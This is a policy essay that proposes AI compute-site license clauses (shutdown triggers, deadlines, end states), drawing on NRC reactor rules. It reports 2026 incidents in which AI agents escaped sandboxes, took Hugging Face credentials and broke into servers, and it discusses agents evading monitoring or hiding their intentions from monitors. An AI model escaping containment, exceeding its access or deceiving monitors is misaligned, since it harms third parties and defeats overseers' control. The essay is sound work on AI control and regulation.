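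False alarms should be rare, though the license must say whether to count computation repeated after a crash. Whether an outsider can verify the count is a separate problem. The main ways to cheat are to split one run into several, rename the last part "fine-tuning", or do some of the training at another site. The license can reduce such cheating by counting all the computation that contributes to the same model.

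The compute limit's main weakness as a trigger is its uncertain relationship to harm, as Hooker argued about compute thresholds in general. OpenAI relies on legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet legal requirements, but not in the framework that sets out its own approach to severe risks. The limit works best as a point at which the operator must ask for more compute.

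The five triggers do unevenly on the four tests:

| Trigger | Can the operator observe it? | Would two engineers agree? | Does it come before the harm? | Is it costly to evade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring out of service | Yes, with planted tests | Yes, if there is a pass mark | Yes | Yes, if the license specifies the runs |
| Agent outside its environment | Yes, if the network logs are complete | Yes, if there is a written list | Often, but the barrier has failed | Yes, if tests count |
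| Theft of weights | Sometimes only afterwards | Only on named signs | Usually not | Not if the operator keeps poor logs |
| Capability without safeguards | Only through tests | Often not | Yes, if the tests are early | No, unless overdue tests count |
| Excess computation | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly; runs can be split |

### What the companies have promised

The leading developers already have policies about when to stop, based mainly on capability thresholds. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The company now recommends safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them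 unilaterally." It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The current policy, version 3.4, commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
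- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their safety.

Each commitment depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack that information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what development may follow. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway.

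The change clearly weakened the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The company remains free to stop for other reasons, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, chief executive Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development itself "both infeasible and undesirable" but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

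OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a firmer promise about development. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI added an exception in 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

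The framework did lead OpenAI to stop some work in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and slowed the model's development as the framework required. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI regarded the original 2023 framework as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

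Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become less definite too. In the first version, from May 2024, the company committed to pausing deployment or development, or adding other protective measures, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, a pause became one possible response, and the company's own governance bodies would make the decisions. The company also warned that its adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

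All three companies can therefore reconsider a stop at the moment when it becomes expensive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is closer to a license condition than any of the capability commitments are, because it specifies an event, a time and an action. But it is still a company procedure, so OpenAI can change it.

A company may also hold back a model for a reason that none of the five triggers covers. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold partly to gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. A drafter could make a failed alignment test a sixth trigger. But the developer would write the test, run it and choose the pass mark, so the next model could pass because the developer had lowered the standard. Until an outside body sets such standards, a failed test is better used as a reason for the regulator to ask questions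 or issue an order.

### Would the triggers have worked in 2026?

According to the dates OpenAI published for the Hugging Face incident, an agent reached the internet without permission on May 26, and a team noticed such access before the end of the month. The escape trigger would have required a halt then, about seven weeks before OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19. In the meantime, from July 10 to 12, agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into the company's servers.

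A halt in May might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI repaired the affected internal service in early July, after an outage, and agents got out again on July 8, the day the company recorded the rebuild as complete. A repair after an earlier halt could have failed in the same way. But a halt would have forced the team's observation to the attention of people with authority over the runs before the agents attacked another company.

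A monitoring trigger could have applied sooner. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and other model use that involved tools. If a license had required full coverage, the operator could not lawfully have begun an unmonitored run in May.

The other triggers would have done little. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute limit set for that generation would probably not have stopped that model. The company first announced on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical capability, and that finding concerned Astra, which took no part in the attack.

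OpenAI did stop promptly in another case. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, it described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. The escape trigger would have required a halt in Anthropic's case as soon as staff established that an agent had escaped, whether or not the agent was being tested.

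A harder case would be monitoring that covers every run but that an agent can evade. If any weakness counted as putting monitoring out of service, no site could operate, because every monitor has weaknesses. If the license instead set a minimum detection rate, a weakness would trigger a halt only if it brought the rate below that minimum. The license must also avoid punishing operators for inviting outside testers, because an operator that faces an immediate shutdown after every bad result will look for more lenient testers.

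### The missing accident model

A skeptic can object that the comparison with reactors is unsound because a reactor's limits come from physics that engineers have tested for decades. Engineers can calculate what happens when coolant pressure rises, test the parts and set a limit with a known margin, but nobody can do this for an AI model. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to making safety cases as rigorous as in nuclear power. When Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin from its testing rules in 2024, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right one. A license that requires a halt at some capability score could therefore set a precise threshold that means little.

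The best reply is that a regulator needs less theory to justify equipment triggers. It can require working monitoring without knowing how a model might cause a catastrophe or how likely that is. It only has to accept that powerful agents are riskier when nobody is watching them, and the July incident supports this. The NRC also accepts evidence short of a full accident model when it lets operating experience justify an LCO.

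This reply makes a convincing case for requiring monitoring, sandboxes and a working means of stopping, but a less convincing one for any particular numerical threshold. Without an accident model, nobody can show that a monitor should catch 95% of planted events rather than 80% or 99.9%, or that the planted events resemble the ones that matter. The 72 hours a reactor crew has to restore a failed diesel generator may also be partly a judgment, but analysts can estimate how much the delay adds to the risk.

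Equipment triggers also do nothing about a dangerous model at a site where all the equipment works. If a model learned to hide its intentions from the monitors, every indicator would look normal while the danger grew. The license therefore still needs a capability trigger, and it should state that this trigger is uncertain. The regulator also still needs the power to issue orders.

Anthropic's experience suggests that any fixed list may also go out of date. The company found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to require an argument that the risk is low. That flexibility suits a company assessing itself, but in a license it would bring back the dispute that a trigger is meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to fix the events in the license and put the test methods and safeguards in an annex. The operator could propose updates to the annex, but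 only the regulator could change it.

### The trigger clause

The clause for the example site relies mainly on equipment and boundaries. It adds the means of stopping to the monitoring trigger, as criterion 3 suggests, and replaces "suspected" theft with named signs of theft. The numbers are illustrative, and the regulator would have to revise the 95% pass mark in particular as it learned how well tests with planted events predicted real failures.

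> Clause 2. Each of the following events is a trigger, even if it happens during a test or evaluation:
>
> (a) Required monitoring, or the system for stopping jobs, is out of service. Monitoring is in service only if it covers every run in which an agent can use tools, keeps complete logs of access to model weights, sends alerts to staff on duty, and has detected at least 95 of the last 100 planted test events.
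>
> (b) An agent gains access to a system or network that is not on the written list for its task. An attempt that the site's controls block is not a trigger. A high-priority alert counts as access unless staff establish within 30 minutes that it is false.
>
> (c) An unauthorized person or program opens or copies model weights or a decoy, or model weights leave the site without a recorded authorization.
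>
> (d) A capability test required by the annex is overdue, or a safeguard that the annex requires for a listed capability is not in place and the operator cannot rule out that a model has reached that capability.
>
> (e) The training of a model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, or a higher limit if the regulator has authorized one in writing. The count includes all training that contributes to the model, at any site and under any name.

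## Setting the deadline and the end state

Clause 2 lists the events that oblige the example site to stop. Each event also needs a deadline and an end state. Switching everything off as fast as possible is not always the safest choice, a problem reactor regulators have also faced.

### The risk of shutting down a reactor

*Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of the NRC's enforcement manual, describes running at power and cold shutdown as the two safest modes for a reactor. Moving between them can add risk. The manual describes a sudden shutdown as a possible "unnecessary transient", a change of state that the plant would be safer without.

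The NRC had examined the question after February 12, 1982, when Unit 1 of the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost its ability to inject water at high pressure. Staff in the agency's regional office worried that the technical specifications could push a normally running plant into a less safe condition. The NRC's *Issue 59* explains that a shutdown can make the plant more likely to need the system that has just failed, and sometimes the shutdown itself uses that system.

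Pacific Northwest Laboratory tried to put numbers on this. Its analysts imagined a boiling-water reactor that had lost both of its systems for injecting water at high pressure. The danger was that the reactor would then also lose feedwater, its normal supply of water. They compared two choices:

- Shut down rapidly. Feedwater flow fell during a startup or shutdown 0.07 times per reactor-year. Assuming 12 shutdowns a year, the analysts took the chance as about 0.01 each time. They assumed that half of these problems came during shutdown and that half of those were a complete loss, which gives 0.0025.
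- Stay at power for one more day. Reactors lost feedwater 0.58 times per reactor-year, or about 0.0016 times per day.

The analysts then traced what else would have to fail before the fuel was damaged. They estimated the risk of fuel damage at 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for the rapid shutdown and 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the extra day at power, so shutting down was slightly riskier. With a day and a half at power the risks were almost equal, and with two days staying at power was riskier (4.3 × 10⁻⁶).

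This result depends on rounding. The analysts divided 0.07 by 12 to get 0.006, then rounded it up to 0.01. Without the rounding, the chance of losing feedwater in a shutdown is about 0.0015, and shutting down becomes marginally safer than waiting a day. The NRC acknowledged how uncertain the calculation was, reclassified the issue as a question of regulatory burden, and passed it to a wider project on improving technical specifications.

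### Stopping at hot shutdown

The NRC's analysis also mentioned a clearer case for change, in which the license required a plant already at hot shutdown to continue to cold shutdown, and the industry pursued this one. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) includes a change for reactors designed by Combustion Engineering, based on a report that the NRC approved in July 2001. The change affects 26 specifications, most of which now let the required shutdown end at hot shutdown (Mode 4).

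The steam generators can still carry heat away from the reactor at hot shutdown, but at cold shutdown the plant relies on a separate cooling system. Past events have shown that the risk of fuel damage during cold shutdown is not negligible. The AC power table for Westinghouse plants, described earlier, also ends at hot shutdown (Mode 4).

The milder end state, Mode 4, does not apply in every case. After checking its proposal, the task force kept cold shutdown for a complete loss of the safety function in either of two instrument systems, because the NRC had not evaluated stopping at Mode 4 in those cases. In 2009 the NRC also asked for a note barring crews from entering Mode 4 during a startup with the equipment still broken, unless they had first assessed the risk.

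### What a sudden stop does to training and to customers

Sudden stops are routine in large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators, or one every 2.8 hours, and only 47 were planned. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so each interruption took less than 17 minutes on average. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of accelerators, the 60,000 that train the frontier model at the example site would be interrupted about 32 times a day. Newer hardware may do better, but any operator training at this scale must be able to recover from a sudden stop.

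Longer halts happen too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The developer loses money and time in such a pause, but it probably wouldn't hurt anyone outside the company.

Stopping service to customers is closer to the reactor problem. A hospital may be using a model to sort urgent messages, or a security team may be using one to respond to an attack, when service stops. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping ready an older model that already meets the license's safeguards and moving customers to it. This would be the site's version of hot shutdown, since the hazard is gone but the useful function continues. Moving customers takes longer than ending a training run, so its deadline should be longer.

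The McGuire problem can also arise at a computing site. One trigger in clause 2 is the failure of the system for stopping jobs, which staff would normally use to comply. They need a second method that does not depend on that system, such as cutting power to the accelerator racks.

### Data centers that leave the grid together

A shutdown can also affect people with no connection to the site. Grid operators must continuously balance supply and demand, and when a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, grid frequency and voltage rise.

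On July 10, 2024, equipment on a transmission line in the eastern United States failed and caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. *Incident Review*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, traced most of the loss to controls that count disturbances. After three disturbances in a minute, these controls switch a data center to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. Grid frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, compared with a normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. Most of the lost demand did not return to the grid for hours.

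PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, had another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in February 2025 and its largest yet on July 22, 2026. In the July event, a line failed in Northern Virginia, and 2,970 megawatts of data centers disconnected from the grid. The resulting jump in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4%. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

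Texas has less room, since its grid can lose at most 3,200 megawatts at once and keep its frequency stable, according to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). ERCOT found four groups of large customers that could exceed this if they drew all the power it has approved for them, though each was drawing less at the time.

The example site's 150 megawatts is under 5% of the Texas threshold, so one site stopping alone should be manageable. About 22 such sites stopping at once would exceed it. This could happen if many licensed sites used the same monitoring software and one bad update disabled it everywhere.

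A gradual reduction avoids most of the problem. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2026) compares seven utilities and grid operators. Only Southern Company sets a numerical limit on how fast a large customer may change its demand in normal operation, at 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate the example site could shed all its load in 7.5 minutes. The accelerators training its frontier model draw 90 megawatts, so they could power down in 4.5 minutes. Restoring the load also requires care, and the California utility PG&E makes customers get permission from its control center before they reconnect.

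A compute license should refer to the utility's current limit instead of copying a number into the text, because these rules are changing quickly. In May 2026, NERC's non-mandatory alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), urged grid companies to find out how fast each computing site can raise and lower its demand, and to set up direct communication with it. Federal regulators have since ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by December 31, 2026. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM each filed proposals in November.

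### Five end states

The site needs several end states, because the triggers call for different things to stop.

| End state | What stops | What keeps running | Triggers it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run paused | One training run or test, including its agents | Everything else | Excess computation; monitoring lost for that run; missing safeguard for a model in training |
| Training stopped | All training and testing, and any other agents that monitoring should cover | Ordinary answers to customers | Monitoring, or the system for stopping jobs, lost across the site |
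| Site isolated | All training and testing, and every outside connection except a filtered channel for customers and the lines used for monitoring and control | Ordinary answers to customers, through the filtered channel | Agent outside its environment; theft of weights |
| Serving stopped | All use of the affected model, by customers and by the operator's own staff | Other models | Missing safeguard for a model already in use |
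| Powered down | The accelerators | Logs, monitoring and cooling | Any trigger, if the operator cannot reach or confirm the required end state |

A pause has to cover tests as well, because clause 2 covers them. An escape calls for isolating the whole site, because other agents may be able to escape the same way and a quick repair may not hold, as OpenAI found in July.

Powering down is the most drastic end state and a poor first choice for most triggers. It cuts off every customer and clears the accelerators' memory, which may hold evidence of what an agent or intruder was doing. Logging and monitoring systems should stay on in every end state, just as a coal mine's gas monitors stay on when the machinery stops.

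None of the five can recall weights that someone has already copied, because the copy can run on accelerators elsewhere. Isolation can only interrupt a copy in progress. If a model's weights took up one trillion bytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the license capped outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights at 100 megabits per second, the theft would take about 22 hours. Such a cap could protect the weights better than a tighter deadline, since staff may need hours just to notice the transfer.

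### Hours or minutes

A drafter who copied the reactor deadline would allow 37 hours, the last time limit in LCO 3.0.3. At the speed assumed for clause 2's compute limit, the whole example site performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.4 × 10²³ operations an hour. In 37 hours it would perform about 5 × 10²⁴, or 5% of a 10²⁶ training run. The 60,000 accelerators that train the frontier model would alone perform about 3% of such a run.

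Most of those 37 hours are for cooling the reactor; the chain reaction has to stop within seven. A computing site has no equivalent of decay heat, because the computation stops when the job ends. Even seven hours would be far too long for an escaped agent. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 10 to 12, so a 37-hour deadline could have spanned much of it.

The deadline should allow enough time for an orderly stop but expire before the harm can occur. For a training run, an orderly stop means saving a checkpoint and reducing power at a rate the grid can accept, which should be possible within 15 minutes. If harm could occur before staff can respond, as with an escaped agent, the license should require automatic suspension. OpenAI's 35-second stop mechanism suggests that this is technically possible.

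Broken monitoring is different because nothing has gone wrong yet, so some time for repair is reasonable. The NRC bases its repair times on engineering judgment, typical repair times and, in some cases, risk calculations. A compute regulator could start with typical repair times, taken from the site's outage records. If almost all outages end within an hour, an hour is enough. The regulator should allow less time than the NRC, which gives a crew 72 hours to fix a diesel generator, because shutting down a reactor early carries its own risks, whereas pausing a training run is about as safe as letting it continue, and usually safer.

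The time allowed for repairs should also shrink as more protection is lost, as it does in the reactor tables. When only monitoring is out, staff can still stop a run if they learn of a problem some other way. If the system for stopping jobs has also failed, they should begin shutting down without waiting for repairs.

### What a halt costs

The example site has 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day to use or sell, so a full day's halt costs the operator $2.4 million for each dollar of the hourly rental price. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour, that is $6 million. Halting only the frontier training run would cost $3.6 million a day, or $150,000 an hour, and less if the operator can give the idle accelerators other permitted work. Rental prices vary by chip and contract and change quickly, so a drafter should use the current price.

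The NRC's analysis estimated that a day of reactor shutdown cost $300,000 in 1980s prices. Even if inflation has roughly tripled that figure, the computing site loses several times as much, so its operator has a strong reason to dispute whether a shutdown has been triggered.

Short stops are cheap, though. At the same price, a false alarm that pauses the frontier run for 30 minutes costs about $75,000 plus any unsaved work, while a two-week pause would cost about $50 million. The license should therefore make the operator stop quickly and, if the alarm proves false, let it restart just as quickly. An operator has less reason to dispute an alarm if it expects a false one to stop the run for half an hour rather than for two weeks while a regulator decides.

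### What a short halt buys

In a recent example of a longer delay, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the decision was not a response to any specific security incident or concern. The delay moves the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei's stated purpose, quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

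The six-week delay may do little to postpone danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

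In the same model, a waiting period before a company may use each new AI model in its own research has a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept this up through a period of rapid AI progress, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks in fully automating AI research and about four weeks in automating nearly all white-collar work. These projections are highly uncertain, but the comparison is plausible because a repeated wait slows every step in which one model helps build the next.

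A shutdown duty like the one in clause 1 would not slow AI progress much either, for example if a site paused one run for three days while its engineers kept working. The duty has to be justified by what it prevents at the site, such as an escaped agent reaching a second company, and by what the operator repairs during the stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar point about companies' temporary slowdowns in September, telling Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time to put in "serious preventative controls".

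Anthropic's delay also shows why a license has to define what must stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretense. There is no public evidence that the delay was one, but a licensed operator could fake a pause by stopping the run named in the declaration and starting a nearly identical one on the same accelerators, so the license has to prohibit this.

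### The deadline clause

The clause for the example site combines these choices. Escape and theft resemble a breached safety limit, so the operator needs permission to restart after either one. A model with a missing safeguard can stay in use for up to 24 hours, which gives customers time to move to another model. This delay is a compromise, and the regulator can order a faster stop if someone is already misusing the model. All the times are illustrative.

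> Clause 3. The operator shall meet the following deadlines, counted from the declaration of a trigger. (a) If monitoring or the system for stopping jobs is out of service, the operator has one hour to repair it and may start no new run in that time. If the repair is not finished by then, the operator has 15 minutes to pause every run that depends on the failed system. If both are out of service, the 15 minutes begin at once. Repair time may not exceed four hours in any 30 days. (b) If an agent is outside its permitted environment, the operator shall isolate the site within 5 minutes and stop all training and testing within 15. The operator shall suspend the agent automatically when a high-priority alert sounds, and keep it suspended while staff check the alert. (c) If weights are opened, copied or moved without authorization, the operator shall isolate the site and stop all training and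 testing by the deadlines in (b). (d) If a capability test is overdue or a safeguard is missing, the operator shall pause training of the model within 15 minutes and stop its use by customers and staff within 24 hours. No one may begin using it in the meantime. (e) If computation exceeds the limit, the operator shall pause the run within 15 minutes. If the operator misses a deadline, or cannot confirm that it has done what this clause requires, it shall power down the accelerators concerned within a further 15 minutes, leaving logs, monitoring and cooling on. The operator shall tell its utility when it begins to reduce demand by more than 20 megawatts, and shall keep to the utility's limit on the rate of change unless this would make it miss a deadline. The operator may not continue a stopped run elsewhere, or use the idle accelerators for work that the same trigger would stop. It may restart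 when the trigger no longer exists or staff have shown that the alarm was false, but after a confirmed event under (b) or (c) it also needs the regulator's written permission.

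## Deciding when the operator may keep running

Clause 3 sets fixed deadlines for the example site, and some of them will be wrong for the circumstances. For instance, the program that plants test events may break while the detectors it tests are still working. Reactor crews face the same problem, and US rules give them four ways to avoid a shutdown that the technical specifications would otherwise require.

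| Route | Who decides | What the plant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departure, 10 CFR 50.54(x) | A senior licensed operator at the plant | Freedom to take a step the license forbids, to protect the public |
| Risk-informed completion time | The operator, by a method the NRC has approved | A longer repair time, up to 30 days |
| Emergency license amendment | The NRC | A changed license |
| Notice of enforcement discretion | An NRC regional administrator, with headquarters' agreement | A few days outside the license without a penalty for it |

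### What the operator can decide alone

Section 50.54(x) lets an operator depart from its license in an emergency when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and can see no step the license allows that would protect people equally well. A senior licensed operator has to approve the departure, but the plant doesn't have to ask the NRC first. For example, a crew fighting a fire might connect two cooling systems that the license requires it to keep separate. The rule doesn't cover an operator that only wants to keep selling electricity while it repairs a diesel generator.

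Risk-informed completion times help with repairs by replacing a fixed 72-hour limit with one based on risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote the method, and the NRC accepted it in May 2007 with limitations and conditions. The operator uses the plant's risk model to estimate how quickly extra risk builds up while the equipment is out. The repair time ends when the added chance of damage to the reactor core reaches 1 in 100,000, or after 30 days if that comes sooner. If something else breaks during the repair, the crew has to recalculate, and the new deadline may be earlier.

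The NRC approves the program once for each plant, and from then on the operator works out each deadline itself, so a lot depends on the method. The NRC offered plants a template for adopting it in March 2012, then raised concerns about the approved template in November 2016, while several applications were pending, according to the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A*. A revised template followed in 2018. Plants are still applying, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, which applied on July 1, 2026 (Craven, 2026, *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications*).

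### Changing the license in a hurry

The NRC normally publishes a proposed license amendment and gives the public 30 days to comment. It can skip the prior notice if the change involves "no significant hazards consideration" and delay would force a plant to shut down or reduce power, or keep it from restarting. Such an amendment can take effect at once even if somebody has asked for a hearing (NRC 2026). The agency will not waive the notice for an operator that created the emergency by applying late.

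An emergency amendment still takes about five days, which is too long for a crew with a 72-hour limit. For these cases there is enforcement discretion, which leaves the license unchanged. The NRC agrees beforehand not to penalize the operator for an expected violation during a stated period.

### Asking for enforcement discretion

A draft request from the Millstone plant in Connecticut shows what an operator has to prove. At 12:35 on December 30, 2025, a steam-driven pump at Unit 3 failed a quarterly test. The pump supplies water to the steam generators in an emergency, and it must reach full pressure within 90 seconds because the accident analysis assumes the generators can go that long without water. The license allowed 72 hours for repair. On the evening of January 1, Ludwig sent the NRC a draft request for 48 more hours and promised to tell the agency by seven the next morning whether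 the operator, Dominion Energy, would need a meeting (*M3 NOED for TS 3.7.1.2*, 2026).

The operator must first show that there is no time for an amendment. It must also show that obeying the license would do something undesirable, such as forcing a shutdown or delaying a startup with no benefit to safety, or requiring a test that doesn't suit the state of the plant. Under its enforcement manual, the NRC will not grant discretion:

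- for maintenance that the operator planned;
- for a violation that has already happened;
- for a license change that it has already refused on technical grounds;
- for operation beyond a safety limit.

Then the operator has to explain the cause. At Millstone, the failure was most likely caused by foreign material in the oil of the pump's governor, which controls the pump's speed. The plant's two other pumps of this type run on electric motors and have no governor, so they could not have had the same fault.

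Compensatory measures come next. These are temporary steps to make up for the missing protection, and each one has to make an accident less likely to start, keep the remaining equipment available or help the crew respond. Ludwig proposed to guard the two electric pumps and the diesel generators against accidental disturbance, postpone all work in the switchyard, limit combustible material in 13 areas, and brief every shift on what to do if the plant lost all AC power. The measures have changed little over the years. When the NRC granted discretion for a diesel generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2003, the operator had promised to barricade a pump, watch the weather and keep workers out of the switchyard.

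The operator also needs a timetable that makes success very likely. Millstone had already replaced the governor, but the linkage between the governor and its valve still needed fine adjustment, and each try took 14 hours. The plan allowed time for the third, fourth and fifth tries and a final test. Even if the crew needed every try, the 12:30 finish on January 4 would come before the requested discretion expired, but only by five minutes.

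The NRC usually gives its decision in a telephone call with about ten of its officials, on a recorded line where possible. NRC staff make their own estimate of the risk, and the inspector stationed at the plant checks the operator's claims. The repair clock keeps running throughout, so an operator cannot gain time just by asking. If the clock expires before the NRC has decided, the crew must start shutting down.

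The operator must follow up with a written request within two working days, and the NRC answers in writing within two more. The NRC publishes its letter whether it grants or refuses the request. It can withdraw the discretion at any time, after which the operator has six hours to explain how the facility will get back within its license. The NRC also normally penalizes any earlier violation that helped cause the problem.

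The NRC applies a separate test during storms. If a government body or grid authority declares an emergency because power is short, the NRC may qualitatively weigh the harm of losing the plant's electricity against the radiological risk of letting it run. The operator has three hours to put its request in writing, rather than two days.

### The risk calculation

The NRC wants "no net increase" in radiological risk during the discretion. The phrase is stricter than the test, which allows a small increase as long as the risk stays within the range the plant accepts during ordinary maintenance. Plants measure it with this formula:

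Added chance of core damage = (core damage frequency with the equipment out − normal frequency) × time

Core damage frequency is the plant risk model's estimate of how many times a year an accident would seriously damage the fuel. The normal figure assumes that nothing is out for maintenance, while the other figure must include everything that is actually out, not just the item in the request.

Suppose the frequency rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year and the operator wants to keep running for five days. The increase is 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and five days is 5/365 of a year, so the added chance is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 810,000. That is about two and a half times the NRC's guideline of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the operator would reach after two days. A second guideline, ten times smaller, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can leave.

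Neither guideline is pass-fail. An operator that exceeds the numerical limit can still argue that its compensatory measures reduce risk in ways not included in the model. It may also make its whole case in a "defensible qualitative manner" instead of using numbers. Millstone did not count compensatory measures in its risk figures.

Risk-informed completion times allow much more added risk than discretion does. Under such a program, the same plant with the same equipment out could run for the full 30 days and add a risk of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 15 times the guideline for discretion. This fits the NRC's expectation that plants with these programs will need discretion only in exceptionally rare circumstances.

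### The feedwater pump at V.C. Summer

Seven weeks before the Millstone failure, a similar pump had failed at V.C. Summer, which Dominion also operates. On November 12, 2025, the turbine that drives the pump ran too fast when it was started for a routine test, and its safety device shut it down. Dominion Energy's *Response to Apparent Violation* (2026) describes worn and misaligned parts in the assembly that controls the turbine's speed, as well as improperly installed parts such as washers. Mechanics rebuilt the linkage and replaced the governor, and the plant declared the pump operable on November 16.

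The NRC's letter granting Summer enforcement discretion is dated November 19. The timing suggests that the letter concerned this pump. If the plant had the usual 72 hours, they ran out on November 15, a day before the repair was finished. A letter four days later fits the NRC's practice of deciding by telephone and writing afterwards.

The NRC had kept the plant under increased oversight since the third quarter of 2025 because of an earlier problem with the pump (NRC, 2026). In March 2026 the agency issued a "white" finding for that problem, the second-lowest of four grades of seriousness (NRC, *2026 Reactor Actions*, 2026).

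At the end of that month the NRC proposed another white finding, for the November failure. Dominion Energy argued for green, the lowest grade. It said that in a real emergency the pump moves about twice as much water as in the test, and the heavier load slows the turbine. Its consultants calculated that the turbine would have peaked about 400 revolutions per minute below the speed that trips it. The pump had also worked on October 14, when the plant needed it, and nobody had touched it since.

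The NRC was not persuaded and made the white finding final on June 29. Its inspectors had found that since 2017 the operator had not planned or carried out preventive maintenance on the linkage under written instructions, as NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (2026) reports.

An operator asking for discretion has to show that it could not reasonably have avoided the problem. If the discretion was for this pump, the NRC had about three days to judge that. Its inspectors took until March to establish that years of missed maintenance were to blame. A regulator cannot investigate a root cause in a few days, so the second step, in which the NRC penalizes the cause after granting the relief, is essential.

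### How often the NRC agrees

The NRC's public list, *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*, has 16 entries for 2020 to 2025, between one and five a year, and none is a denial. For 2010 to 2025 it has 53 entries, including the last two denials, which were for the Farley plant in Alabama in July 2012 and Wolf Creek in Kansas in October 2013.

The NRC's true refusal rate is unknown, even though the list shows almost no refusals, because the list leaves out requests that operators drop. Operators first talk to the NRC informally, and one with a weak case can drop it then, before making a formal request, which leaves no letter to publish. A compute regulator could easily avoid this gap by publishing withdrawn requests too.

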